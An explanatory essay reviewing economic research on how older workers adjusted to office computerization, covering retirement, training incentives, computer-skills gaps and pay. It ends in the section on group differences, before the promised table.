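# How older workers fared when offices were computerized, and what that implies for AI

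## What office computerization was, and whom it reached late in their careers

Office computerization is the spread of computers, software and networks through clerical, administrative, professional and managerial work. In the United States it ran mainly from about 1980 to the mid-2000s. Many of the people whose work it changed were in their forties, fifties or sixties and had spent decades in an occupation before it was computerized. Some learned to use computers and carried on. Others changed jobs or retired, not always when they wanted to. Economists have since tried to work out how many did each and what they lost, and their findings are newly useful now that generative AI is entering the same offices.

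Office computerization affected a large part of the workforce. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for the US Congress, put the number of Americans working in offices at about 45 million, roughly 45 percent of all workers. Labor made up about 85 percent of the cost of running an office, so employers had a clear reason to buy machines that saved clerical hours.

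### From the payroll department to every desk

The first office computers were mainframes, room-sized machines that specialists ran. Large companies began using them for payroll and accounts in the 1950s, and the practice spread in the 1960s. Minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper, brought business software to more firms in the 1970s, though most clerks used computers only to enter data at a terminal. "Word processing," which later came to mean a type of program, then meant gathering typists into a central department to type the firm's dictation on automatic typewriters and, later, special-purpose computers.

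According to the Office of Technology Assessment, people with no computer training began to use their own small computers between about 1978 and 1980. IBM announced its Personal Computer on August 12, 1981, at prices from $1,565 (IBM, 1981). According to the Computer History Museum's *The IBM PC*, the IBM name reassured doubtful firms, which went on to buy PCs in bulk. Firms bought them largely to run spreadsheets, which recalculate a whole table when one figure changes, and word processors, which let a typist correct a page without retyping it. By the end of the 1980s most offices kept a typewriter only for forms and envelopes.

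Employers were already linking their machines into networks in 1985. Email and the internet reached ordinary offices in the 1990s. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind most US job statistics, first included a question about internet use at work in 1997.

Computers changed how managers and secretaries divided their work. In the 1970s, a manager dictated a letter, and a secretary typed, corrected and mailed it and filed a paper copy. In *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, Hudomiet and Willis (2021) traced computer use through US surveys from 1984 to 2017 and found that managers and secretaries took up computers along the same growth curve. Managers began typing their own letters and reports, and secretaries finished the electronic versions, sent them and kept the electronic archive. Each secretary could now serve more managers, and many of the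 secretaries who stayed became office assistants, whose duties and software depended on whether they worked for a doctor, a professor or a salesman.

Computerization divided up the secretary's job instead of handing all of it to a machine. Managers took over the typing, filing became a software task, and the remaining work called for different skills. Managers had to learn too. Hudomiet and Willis point out that many men born between 1931 and 1941 had to learn to type before they could use a PC.

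### Which tasks the computer took, and which it helped

The standard account of this sorting is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how dull or familiar the task feels. Adding up a column of invoices is routine, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Most adults drive through city traffic without much thought, but in 2003 driving counted as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of this difficulty, "We can know more than we can tell."

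Computers replaced people in routine tasks. They made people more productive at nonroutine mental work, such as solving a new problem or persuading a client. A lawyer with a searchable database does better research, and a manager with current sales figures makes better decisions. Computers had little effect on nonroutine physical work such as cleaning.

Autor and colleagues turn this into a short model. Output is

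Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. L_R and C simply add together, so a computer is a perfect stand-in for a routine worker, and no employer will pay for routine labor more than the computer costs. When the price of computing falls by 10 percent, routine pay falls by 10 percent too. Firms then use more routine work, since it now costs less, and each nonroutine worker becomes more valuable. If the two kinds of work carry equal weight (β = 0.5), the same 10 percent fall in price raises nonroutine pay by about 11 percent. Some workers switch to nonroutine tasks, and computers meet all the growth in demand for routine ones.

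In the model, every worker can choose freely between the two kinds of task, and neither age nor the cost of retraining is included. Autor and colleagues note that if workers could not leave their tasks, the effects on productivity would still hold, but nobody would switch. A 58-year-old bookkeeper may be closer to that case.

They matched the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which examiners had scored the demands of more than 12,000 jobs, to census and survey data on workers aged 18 to 64. They put each kind of task on a scale with an average of 50 in 1960. Routine mental work had grown in the 1960s but began to fall as computers spread. Between 1970 and 1998 it fell by 8.7 points, while analytic work rose by 6.8 and work that involves directing and dealing with people rose by 11.5. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 also computerized more. A ten-point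 difference in routine share went with a difference of about 13 points in the share of workers using a computer on the job in 1997. But the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer adoption, and the Dictionary covered service jobs thinly.

Routine jobs sat in the middle of the pay scale. Belbase and Chen (2019), in *How Did Computerization Since the 1980s Affect Older Workers?*, give median incomes for 2017 of $24,000 in nonroutine physical jobs, $35,000 in routine jobs and $56,000 in nonroutine mental jobs. They argue that many routine jobs, such as bookkeeping, followed systems people had invented. Clerks needed some training to learn the rules, which kept their pay above the bottom, but the rules could be copied into software, so middle-paying jobs declined. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, ranked 330 occupations by their 1980 pay and found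 that the best-paid and worst-paid tenths grew by 10 to 25 percent as a share of employment by 2005, while most of the lower middle shrank. They attribute this to offshoring as well as computers.

Pay sometimes rose in occupations that lost jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two routine occupations between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Software took over the simple accounting tasks, leaving harder ones that fewer people could do, but it took over the skilled part of inventory work, leaving counting and stocking. An older accounting clerk could therefore come out ahead if she could do the remaining work.

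Generative AI does not fit the first step of this account, because nobody has to write the rules down. It is software that learns patterns from a very large body of examples, then produces text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) treat this ability to learn by induction as what sets modern AI apart from earlier technology.

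### The generations that had already left school

Americans who turned 65 in 2017 were born in 1952 and finished high school around 1970, when computers were still used mostly for science and accounting in large organizations. Hudomiet and Willis conclude from this that nearly every American who retired before 2017 had finished high school before computers mattered much in the job market. Those who learned to use computers did so at work.

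Year of birth decided how much working life was left when the machines came.

| Born | Age in 1970 | Age when the IBM PC appeared (1981) | Age in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 50 | 61 | 77 |
| 1931 | 39 | 50 | 66 |
| 1941 | 29 | 40 | 56 |
| 1952 | 18 | 29 | 45 |

Someone born in 1920 could retire roughly when the PC arrived, but someone born in 1931 was 50 by then, with perhaps fifteen years still to work and younger colleagues joining who had used computers at school. These workers had chosen their schooling and occupations with little idea that computers were coming. Hudomiet and Willis measure the resulting mismatch as a "knowledge gap", the estimated probability that a worker aged 50 to 69 does not use a computer in a job where one would be useful.

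### An even average

National figures by and large do not show older workers falling behind. Belbase and Chen, at Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, used the Current Population Survey to compare workers aged 55 to 64 with workers aged 25 to 54. Between 1979 and 2017, the share of workers in routine jobs fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent in the older group and from 55.1 to 35.7 percent in the younger. The older group's share fell slightly more slowly, by 15.5 points against 19.4, but the difference was small enough for Belbase and Chen to conclude that older workers "fared just like the rest of the population."

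The researchers give two reasons why older workers rode out computerization. First, older workers learned to use computers. In the late 1990s, 49.0 percent of them used one, compared with 60.8 percent of the younger group; by 2012, the figures were 85.6 and 87.7 percent. Second, older workers as a group became better educated, with the share of college graduates rising from 11.5 percent in 1979 to 31.8 percent in 2017. The center summarized the research for general readers as *Older Workers Ride Out Computer Age*.

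The numbers don't fully support that title. They are snapshots of an age group, as Belbase and Chen acknowledge in a note, and the people in the group change over time. Those aged 55 to 64 in 1979 were born around 1920, while those in 2017 were born in the 1950s and early 1960s. Much of the move out of routine work could have happened because better-educated people reached 55, even if no workers changed jobs.

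The shares also leave out anyone who has stopped working. If 54 of 100 workers aged 55 to 64 hold routine jobs and ten of those 54 give up and retire, 44 of the remaining 90 are in routine work. The routine share has fallen from 54 to 49 percent, which could be mistaken for successful adjustment.

Autor and Dorn divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. Between 1980 and 2005, zones that had started with many routine jobs lost them among workers of every age. Among workers with at least a year of college, gains in well-paid professional and technical jobs offset much of the loss for the young (16 to 29), while the offsetting gains for older workers (55 to 64) were mostly in low-paid jobs. Older workers without college did worse, losing ground in well-paid jobs too. These are net changes in who held which jobs, so they don't show what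 happened to individual workers, some of whom may have moved between zones.

In the same country, over much the same years, workers aged 55 to 64 left routine jobs almost as fast as everybody else, yet in places where those jobs had been most common, people of that age ended up in worse-paid work. Both findings can be true if growing numbers of graduates were reaching 55 in good jobs while secretaries and clerks of the same age moved into lower-paid work or stopped working. To identify who lost out, researchers have to follow particular occupations, places and birth cohorts, and count the people who left work altogether.

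### Working, looking for work, or neither

That counting uses official categories that differ from everyday speech. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, a person is employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, so a laid-off office manager who works five hours in a shop that week is employed. Unemployed people have no job, are available for one, and have actively looked for one in the past four weeks, for example by sending an application. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed. Everyone else, including retirees who don't want work, is outside the labor force, which economists call non-participation.

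Non-participation also includes a 59-year-old typist who would like to work but has stopped applying because she thinks employers find her too old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes her as a "discouraged worker" if she has searched within the past year and could take a job, and leaves her out of the main unemployment rate. Many older people could lose office jobs without that rate changing much, so for workers near pension age it is more useful to track moves from employment to non-participation.

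### Two ways to isolate a cause

Autor and colleagues would ideally have compared two identical, closed economies, with the price of computing collapsing in only one. Nobody can run that experiment, so research on older workers repeatedly uses two substitutes.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event should have affected less. Suppose that in a computerizing occupation the share of workers aged 50 to 69 who leave work each year rises from 10 to 16 percent, while the share among colleagues aged 40 to 49 rises from 3 to 5 percent. Subtracting the younger group's 2-point rise from the older group's 6-point rise removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, and leaves 4 points that might be due to computers. The method works only if the two groups' exit rates would otherwise have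 changed by the same amount, which might not be true if, for example, pension rules changed only for the older group. If computers also pushed some of the younger group out of work, the subtraction would understate the effect of computers on the older group.

Workers who learn to use a computer may retire later, but perhaps they learned because they already planned to keep working. Researchers can address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that pushes some people toward computers and has no other connection with when they retire. Suppose a firm installs PCs floor by floor, in an order that depends only on the wiring. If computer use is 40 percentage points higher on the early floors and retirement is 4 points lower, then using a computer cuts retirement by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. Nobody can prove from the data alone that the floor has no other connection with retirement,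 since one floor might, for instance, house an older department. The estimate also applies only to people whose computer use depended on their floor, which excludes workers who would have refused a computer on any floor.

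## Why learning a new tool pays less when retirement is near

Economists treat learning to use a computer as an investment. The worker or her employer pays at the start, in course fees and slow weeks at the keyboard, and collects the gains over whatever working years remain. Training pays if

Σ (from t = 1 to T) g(1−d)^(t−1) / (1+r)^t > C

where C is the cost, g is the yearly gain while the skill is fresh, T is the number of working years left, d is the share of the skill's value that disappears each year as the tool changes, and r is the interest rate. Later gains count for less for two reasons. By year t the skill has been going out of date for t−1 years, and money that arrives later is worth less today. Spitz (2005), in *The Effects of Changes in the Unemployment Compensation System*, sets out a textbook version that omits d and takes T to be 65 minus the worker's age.

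Suppose a word-processing course costs $6,000, counting lost working time, and makes a typist $1,500 a year more productive. The interest rate is 5 percent. The total gains, in today's money, come to:

| Working years left | Skill never dates (d = 0) | Skill loses 10% a year | Skill loses 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4,085 | $3,703 | $3,346 |
| 5 | $6,494 | $5,373 | $4,460 |
| 10 | $11,583 | $7,859 | $5,604 |
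| 20 | $18,693 | $9,542 | $5,974 |

If the skill never becomes outdated, a typist with three years left before retirement gets back about two thirds of the cost of the course and would do better to skip it, while one with twenty years left gets back more than three times the cost. The course breaks even in the fifth year, so being close to retirement discourages learning even when the worker is able to learn.

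If the skill loses a fifth of its value every year, neither typist earns back the cost of the course. Extra years barely help, because the sum approaches but never reaches g/(r+d), which here is $6,000. Even an 18-year-old would lose money. Fast obsolescence discourages learning at every age and shrinks the advantage of being young. The typist with twenty years left gains $14,608 more from the course than the one with three if the skill lasts, but only $2,628 more if it loses 20 percent a year. In that case, a lower price changes the answer more than youth does, and at $3,000 the course would pay for everyone in the table.

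The example treats T as fixed, but workers choose when to retire, and a new skill might change that choice. A typist who planned to leave in three years might stay for five if she could do the new work comfortably, and five years are enough to make learning worthwhile when the skill lasts. If she learns and then stays, she may have learned because she already planned to stay, or the new skill may have persuaded her to. Most of the disagreement in this research comes from the difficulty of telling these two explanations apart.

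### Age or the approach of retirement

Older workers used computers less than younger ones did. They may have found computers harder to learn, or they may have had too few working years left to make learning them worthwhile. Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, concluded that impending retirement, rather than age alone, explained the difference. She used the Current Population Survey and the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed the same older Americans every two years since 1992.

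Schleife (2005), in *Computer Use and the Employment Status of Older Workers*, reports that Friedberg followed successive birth cohorts and found computer use essentially flat up to age 53. Use fell only among people in their late fifties and sixties, who had kept pace with younger workers until then. If computers simply became harder to learn with age, use should have declined gradually through the forties. Schleife's own figures for German men who worked full-time in 1997 show a similar pattern: 46 percent of those aged 25 to 34 used a computer at work, 50 percent of those aged 35 to 54, and 36 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

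A 60-year-old is both older and nearer retirement than a 50-year-old, though, so the shape of the curve can't fully separate the effect of age from the effect of nearing retirement. A better test would change when some people retire but not others of the same age. Governments come close to doing this when they change benefits and pensions.

Spitz studied how changes to unemployment benefits in West Germany affected older workers' computer use. Until the end of 1984, unemployed people of any age could claim benefits for at most 12 months. Between July 1987 and April 1997, people aged 54 and over could claim for up to 32 months. From 1986, unemployed people over 58 could also draw benefits without committing to look for work, so someone who lost a job at 55 could live on benefits until the pension system took over. These rules made it easier to stop working early (a smaller T) and losing a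 job less costly (a smaller g). Spitz compared employees aged 54 to 64 with those under 42 in four surveys between 1979 and 1998/99, covering about 83,000 people in all. With education, sex and occupation held constant, the older group's computer use had fallen 2.9 percentage points further behind the younger group's between 1979 and 1985/86, and 10.1 points further behind between 1979 and 1991/92. By 1998/99, after the government had cut the maximum to 28 months, the gap was 7.4 points wider than in 1979.

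Spitz concludes that incentives mattered more than ability. The timing fits that conclusion, but some of the details don't. Employees aged 44 to 48 showed no shortfall, even though their maximum entitlement rose from 12 months to 22. The comparison also starts from 1979, when fewer than 6 percent of workers used a computer. Spitz treats use in that year as nearly equal across ages, but workers over 50 were already less than half as likely to use one as those under 50 (about 3 percent against about 7 percent).

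Pension reforms are a more direct test because they change the length of working life. In *Working Life and Human Capital Investment*, Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues (2023) studied a German reform that raised the earliest retirement age by three years for many women born after a cut-off date. Women born just before and just after that date should differ in little else. Those who had to wait longer were 4.4 percentage points more likely to take part in on-the-job training, an increase of 28.8 percent. The increase occurred only among women with a college degree.

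Researchers found similar responses in two other countries. *The effects of pension rights and retirement age on training participation* compares male Dutch public employees born in 1949 with those born in 1950, whose pension rights the government had cut. The younger men expected to retire later and took more courses, but only if they worked in large organizations. Chinetti (2022) found that an Italian reform that lengthened working lives also increased training, and that employer sponsorship did not explain the increase. These studies count training of any kind, so we can't tell from them whether anyone learned to use a computer. They do support the part of the formula that matters most for older workers, since some people invested more when T went up. But the Dutch and German results show that a longer horizon did little to increase training among people without a degree or a large employer.

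### Whether older people had more trouble with computers

Borghans and ter Weel (2002), in *Do older workers have more trouble using a computer than younger workers?*, found that age did not predict computer use in Britain once they accounted for pay and the tasks in each job. This gives little support to the idea that older workers couldn't cope with computers. Their Dutch article, *Computers zijn geen probleem voor ouderen* (2001) ("Computers are no problem for older people"), gives the full calculations, which use a 1997 survey of the skills of employed Britons.

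Workers aged 30 to 44 used computers most. Pay was the strongest predictor of computer use. Borghans and ter Weel's explanation is that saving an hour of work is worth more when the employee is better paid. In the formula, well-paid workers have a larger g. Reading, writing, arithmetic and listening to colleagues were also associated with more computer use, and physical strength with less. Once these factors were taken into account, age had no statistically significant association with computer use.

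That last result is weaker than it sounds. With pay and tasks held constant, the odds of using a computer were about 25 percent lower for workers aged 50 to 60 than for workers in their twenties. The margin of error includes odds less than half as high and odds somewhat higher, so there could easily be a real difference of moderate size.

Older workers had weaker computer skills than the youngest, but workers aged 50 to 60 scored about the same as those in their thirties and forties. In the longer summary of their working paper, Borghans and ter Weel put the main dividing line between workers aged 20 to 29 and everybody else. The payback formula can't explain a line at 30, since a 35-year-old has three decades left to use new skills. Borghans and ter Weel attribute the gap to people in their twenties having used computers at school, where they had plenty of time to explore what the machines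 could do.

Borghans and ter Weel found that weaker computer skills did not seem to lower wages. Computer users earned 22 to 25 percent more than non-users, and the premium was much the same whether their skills were middling or very good. Only users with almost no skill earned less, and that difference vanished when the analysis excluded people who had only recently begun to use a computer. The pattern was the same for workers aged 50 to 60 as for younger ones. Borghans and ter Weel thought that most jobs used computers for routine tasks and that people learned what they needed when the machine arrived. They doubted that schools or courses needed to spend much time on computer skills.

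The survey covered only people who had jobs, so it missed any clerk who gave up on the new system and retired. Borghans and ter Weel tried to allow for this by checking whether sectors and occupations with more computers had fewer older workers, and found no relation. But data from a single year can't rule out such departures. An occupation that started with many older workers could have lost a good number of them and still had an average share in 1997.

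### Steady change and sudden change

Speed enters the formula through d, and much of the evidence on speed predates the office PC. In *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers* (1990, final version 1993), Bartel and Sicherman matched productivity growth and training requirements in 35 industrial sectors to the National Longitudinal Surveys of Older Men for 1966 to 1983.

*Technological Change and the Labor Market* (1999), the researchers' summary of their own work, explains why theory alone can't predict whether fast technical change leads people to retire earlier or later. Fast change makes skills go out of date sooner, which makes training less worthwhile and encourages people to leave. But it may also lead firms to train people continually, and workers who have just trained have a reason to stay and collect the gains. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

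In the data, men in industries with higher average rates of technical change retired later. An unexpected acceleration in technical change led men to retire earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

The payback example helps explain how both can be true. A man who has taken a short course every year may need only $1,500 of extra training to handle the next machine. Even if he has three years left to work and the skill loses 20 percent of its value a year, he gains $3,346, which covers the training. A man whose industry changes all at once after two decades without change faces the full $6,000, with the same three years to recover it.

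Schleife found something similar for computers in Germany. Men aged 55 to 64 were more likely to use a computer if their occupation used them heavily. But for a given level of use in the occupation, a jump in that use within the previous three years made these men less likely to use one, and the effect was more than twice as large as among men aged 26 to 45. Older men seem to have kept up better in occupations that had computerized earlier.

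Bartel and Sicherman's evidence is a limited guide to offices. It covers only men and ends two years after IBM launched its PC. They also had no direct measure of the technology each man faced, so they used his industry's productivity growth, which can rise for reasons unrelated to new machines.

Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí (2016), in *A new look at technical progress and early retirement*, returned to the question with later data and got a less clear-cut answer. They used the Health and Retirement Study from 1992 to 2010, with almost 22,000 observations of about 6,000 men aged 50 to 64. For each man, they calculated how much productivity had grown in his main industry since he started work. They reasoned that skills begin to erode on the first day of a career, so looking only at the last few years would miss part of the effect. They then checked whether men who were working at one interview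 had fully or partly retired by the next, two years later.

Workers in industries with more technical change were more likely to retire early, except at the highest levels of change, where the pattern reversed. Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí give the example of a single white man with 30 years' experience, a pension and no health insurance. His chance of retiring is 3 percent if productivity in his industry has grown by 50 percent on their measure, and 6 percent if it has grown by 150 percent. It peaks at 7.7 percent when growth reaches 260 percent, then falls back to around 6 percent. Only about 15 percent of the observations have growth above 260 percent.

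Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí explain the reversal with two effects named in Ahituv and Zeira's *Technical Progress and Early Retirement* (2011). The erosion effect encourages retirement, because new technology requires learning and people near retirement gain little from learning it. Technical progress also raises pay, which makes another year of work more attractive; this is the wage effect. Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí think the wage effect is stronger only when the change is very large. They also speculate that large changes may come from general-purpose tools such as computers, which people have more reason to learn, but they don't test that.

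The evidence that early retirement rises with technical change is much stronger than the evidence that it falls again at the highest levels of change. When each man is compared with himself over time, the risk of early retirement rises throughout the data, and the estimated turning point is about twice the largest value observed. This method may distort the estimates, because a man's score depends heavily on the year he started work, which never changes. Among women, too, the risk only rises with technical change.

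Technical change had no effect on early retirement among men who reported more than 100 hours of training in their working lives. Among men who never changed sector or occupation, who perhaps had fewer alternatives, the effect was about two to three times the average. The men who trained may have differed in other ways, such as health or ambition, so the lack of an effect among them doesn't prove that more training would have kept the others at work.

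The two studies disagree about sudden change. Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí found no statistically clear effect from productivity growth in the five years before the interview, whereas Bartel and Sicherman thought that sudden change late in a career mattered a good deal. The ages sampled may explain part of the difference, since Bartel and Sicherman's effect was strongest from age 65 and Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí's sample stops at 64.

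### Whether using a computer kept people at work

Friedberg also found that computer users retired later than non-users. In the 1999 version of the paper, non-users in the Health and Retirement Study were 25 percent more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1996. Some of them may have chosen not to learn computers because they already planned to leave.

To get around this, Friedberg used average computer use among prime-age (mid-career) workers in the same type of job as an instrumental variable. If nearly all the 35-year-olds in an insurance office use computers, the work evidently requires it, and a 58-year-old there probably uses one too, regardless of her retirement plans. Schleife reports that by the 2003 version of the paper, the instruments were average use in the worker's occupation and industry, along with recent changes in those averages.

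This removes the worker's own plans from the comparison, but not other differences between jobs. An insurance office may offer lighter work and a better pension than a warehouse, and people may stay longer for those reasons. Friedberg controlled for many characteristics of the worker and the job, but may have missed some.

Friedberg's estimates changed from draft to draft. An undated version uses only the 1992 and 1994 interviews, so it probably came first. In it, she found that non-users were 28 percent more likely to leave work and, with the instrument, that using a computer lowered the probability of retirement by 30 percent. In 1999, with two more years of data, she described the instrumental estimates as inconclusive, though they leaned toward the same answer, especially for people aged 55 to 59. The summary of her 2001 version omits that caveat and says the estimates "suggest that computer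 use directly lowers the probability of retirement." In the 2003 article, the effect is up to 25 to 30 percent and is strongest for workers in their late fifties.

The effect has the same direction in every version, and the age group is the same in both versions that single one out. The size is less clear, partly because the wording differs. The 2003 article describes a rise in the likelihood of continuing to work, while the undated version describes a fall in the likelihood of retiring. If 20 of every 100 people would otherwise leave over the period, cutting that number by 30 percent means that 14 leave and 86 stay, instead of 80. Raising the 80 who stay by 25 percent would mean that nobody leaves. A fall in retirements is the far more plausible reading, and it makes the effect of using a computer useful but modest.

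A German study found weaker evidence of the same effect. Schleife followed 581 men aged 50 to 60 who worked full-time in 1997. By 1999, 24 percent of those who did not use a computer had retired, moved to part-time work or become unemployed, compared with 10 percent of those who did. By 2001 the figures were 39 and 31 percent. With other characteristics held constant, computer users were 11.8 percentage points less likely to make such a change over the first two years, but the difference over four years was not statistically significant.

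Schleife then used an instrument of her own, whether the man had a computer at home, and found no significant effect over either period. She concluded that the German data do not support the idea that computers keep older workers in full-time jobs. But her estimate for the two-year period only fell from 11.8 points to 11.2, while its margin of error doubled, so the loss of significance has more to do with a small sample than with the effect disappearing. A home computer is also a doubtful instrument, since a man might buy one because he plans to keep working or because he looks forward to having time for it in retirement.

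Schleife could not use Friedberg's instrument, because in her data a man's occupation was related to whether he left full-time work. Spitz tried it on 765 German employees who were aged 50 to 62 in 1997. Adjusting only for age, she found that computer users were 8.9 percentage points more likely to be working in 1998, 5.8 points in 1999 and 3.4 points in 2000. Once she also adjusted for education and sex, only the 1999 difference remained statistically clear, and by 2003 the estimate was negative and very imprecise. Hudomiet and Willis call the results of this research "mixed", citing Friedberg and Schleife among others. The German estimates are about what one would expect if using a computer delayed retirement by a year or two, because the difference would be visible at first and then fade as the users retired too.

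## The temporary computer skills gap and its effect on retirement and pay

Friedberg, Schleife and Spitz compared individual computer users with non-users. Hudomiet and Willis compared occupations and years. They examined how far older workers in each occupation lagged behind colleagues in their forties, how that lag changed between 1984 and 2017, and whether more older workers left or lost pay when the lag was widest. Their working paper came out in 2021, and the journal *Labour Economics* published it in 2022 with the same main findings.

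### Measuring the gap

Most of the data come from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. Hudomiet and Willis used six rounds between 1984 and 2003 that asked people whether they used a computer at work, and seven between 1997 and 2017 that asked about the internet at work. They sorted workers into 191 occupations, defined the same way throughout.

For each group of older workers, the knowledge gap is

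gap = Pr(G) × (1 − Pr(K | G))

where G means that computers are useful in the job and K means that the worker knows how to use them. Pr(K | G) is the chance that a worker knows how, given that computers would be useful. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), has a simple example. Suppose that in 1992, 70 percent of secretaries aged 40 to 49 used a word processor instead of a typewriter, and 60 percent of secretaries over 50 did. Computers are then useful to 70 percent of secretaries, and six in seven of the older ones who need the skill have it. The gap is 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.1.

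The survey records only whether people use a computer. To get from there to usefulness and knowledge, Hudomiet and Willis make three assumptions:

- People use a computer at work if, and only if, it is useful in their job and they know how.
- Everyone under 50 learns to use a computer if it is useful in their job.
- Among workers with the same occupation and background, computers are as useful to people aged 50 to 69 as to people aged 40 to 49.

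The assumption that everyone under 50 learns is the weakest, since plenty of 45-year-olds must have struggled with their first PC. Hudomiet and Willis concede that it is "likely a strong assumption in reality." It is safer to read the gap as the difference in computer use between people in their forties and their older colleagues, which is all it measures if the assumption is false. The assumption of equal usefulness is also doubtful. If an accounting firm gives its oldest accountant the clients who still want paper ledgers, she counts as lacking a skill when she may only have a different job.

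The gap was largest among highly skilled workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It was smaller among less skilled workers and peaked later, because their jobs computerized later or hardly at all. The gap was larger at older ages. Computer programmers never had one, since they all used computers in the 1980s. Among property managers, some sales workers and supervisors of mechanics, older workers still lagged well behind younger colleagues around 2010. In most occupations the gap had closed by the mid-2010s, though by then the evidence was data on internet use, because the survey had stopped asking about computers at work.

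The gap in computer use between older and younger workers can close without any older worker learning to use a computer. Suppose 60 of 100 older secretaries use a word processor, compared with 70% of younger ones. If ten of the 40 older secretaries who still use typewriters retire, 60 of the remaining 90 use a word processor, and the gap falls from 10 points to about 3. The gap also narrows as people who learned in their thirties turn 50 and join the older group. Convergence by 2017 therefore doesn't mean that the people who were behind in 1990 caught up.

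### Two comparisons

Households in the Current Population Survey take part for four months, leave for eight and return for four more. This let Hudomiet and Willis check what the same person was doing a year later. They estimated the effect of the computer skills gap in two ways.

The over-time comparison uses only workers aged 50 to 69:

outcome = β × gap + age effect + group effect + year effect

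β is the effect of the gap on an outcome, such as whether a person who had a job has left the labor force a year later. Each of the 24,448 groups is a combination of occupation, education, race, sex and five-year age band. For example, the gap among secretaries in their late fifties might be 0.15 in 1990 and 0.05 in 2005. The group effect removes whatever is always true of these secretaries, and the year effect removes whatever happened to all older workers in 1990. The estimate of β then depends on whether unusually many of these secretaries left the labor force when their gap was unusually wide.

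The age comparison is a form of difference-in-differences. It adds younger workers, usually those aged 40 to 49, and a separate effect for every group in every year. It then tests whether older secretaries left at a higher rate relative to younger ones when the computer skills gap between them was wide. Hudomiet and Willis consider this the more reliable method.

Each method covers a weakness of the other. A national change that led older people to retire later, such as a pension reform, can't distort the over-time comparison, but it could distort the age comparison if it came while the gaps were closing. A shock to one occupation could distort the over-time comparison but not the age comparison. Neither method removes the effect of a shock that specifically hit older workers in computerizing occupations while their gap was wide.

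### More people left work, and few were looking for another job

In the over-time comparison, a gap of 0.1 is estimated to move 1.0 extra worker in every 100 from employment to non-participation each year. The estimate from the age comparison is 1.2, or 1.4 if the younger group starts at 25 instead of 40. About 8 in 100 workers aged 50 to 69 made this move in an average year, so these estimates amount to an increase of about 13 to 18 percent. Gaps of 0.1 were not uncommon in higher-skilled occupations in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

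If 8 percent of workers stop work every year, about 43 of every 100 are still working after ten years, compared with 39 at a rate of 9 percent and 37 at 9.4 percent. The higher rates would therefore mean four to six more people in every hundred stopping work within the decade. This overstates the loss, because the computer skills gap was closing. If it shrank steadily from 0.1 to almost nothing over the ten years, 40 or 41 people would still be working, a loss of two or three. The calculation also applies one rate to every age and assumes that nobody goes back to work.

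Hudomiet and Willis checked the result in the Health and Retirement Study by following people aged 55 to 59 until they were 65. The survey has no younger workers, so they could use only the comparison over time. A gap of 0.1 went with about nine months less work, against an average of 7.3 years, with a margin of error from about six weeks to seventeen months. People in occupations with a wider gap also expected to retire earlier. A gap of 0.1 lowered their own estimate of the chance of working past 65 by almost 7 percentage points, against an average of 31 percent. There was no clear evidence that they enjoyed work less or were more depressed.

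It is hard to believe the estimate that a gap of 0.1 lowers the share of people working full time at 65 by nearly 12 points. Only 24 percent of the sample worked full time at that age, so the gap would cut the share almost in half, far more than the larger survey implies. The sample for this part had about 6,000 people spread over many occupations, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

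The gap had no reliable effect on moves into unemployment. The estimated effect is slightly negative in the over-time comparison and almost exactly zero in the age comparison. Most of the older workers who left were not looking for another job a year later. But the interviews are a year apart, so someone who searched for six months, gave up and called herself retired would count as having moved straight out of the labor force.

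Production workers were an exception. Among older machine operators and laborers, a gap of 0.1 was associated with about one extra person in 100 becoming unemployed each year, with no clear rise in non-participation. Older office workers who fell behind tended to leave the labor force instead.

### Lower pay, partly from working less

Hudomiet and Willis got their pay data from a yearly supplement to the survey, which asks people every March what they earned in the previous calendar year. A gap of 0.1 lowered annual pay by 6 to 7 percent. That figure combines lower pay rates with less work, because someone who retires in June has about half a year's earnings even if her hourly pay never fell.

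To separate lower hourly pay from less work, Hudomiet and Willis looked at people who worked at least 50 weeks of the year. Among them, the loss is still about 6 percent in the comparison over time, but it shrinks to about 2.5 percent in the age comparison. More than half of the 6 percent therefore seems to come from things that also lowered the pay of colleagues in their forties. Even the 2.5 percent may not all be a fall in hourly pay, since a person can work 50 weeks a year part-time. The gap also made part-time work more common. A gap of 0.1 raised the yearly share moving to it from full-time work by 0.6 points, from an average of 5.3 percent.

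In the Health and Retirement Study, which records hourly pay, a skills gap of 0.1 lowered that pay by about 9 percent. But the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 16 percent, so this doesn't settle the question.

### Women, office workers and people in their early sixties

The effects differed a good deal between groups. The figures are for a gap of 0.1 and come from the age comparison. "None clear" means the estimate is too close to zero, given its margin of error, to count as an effect.

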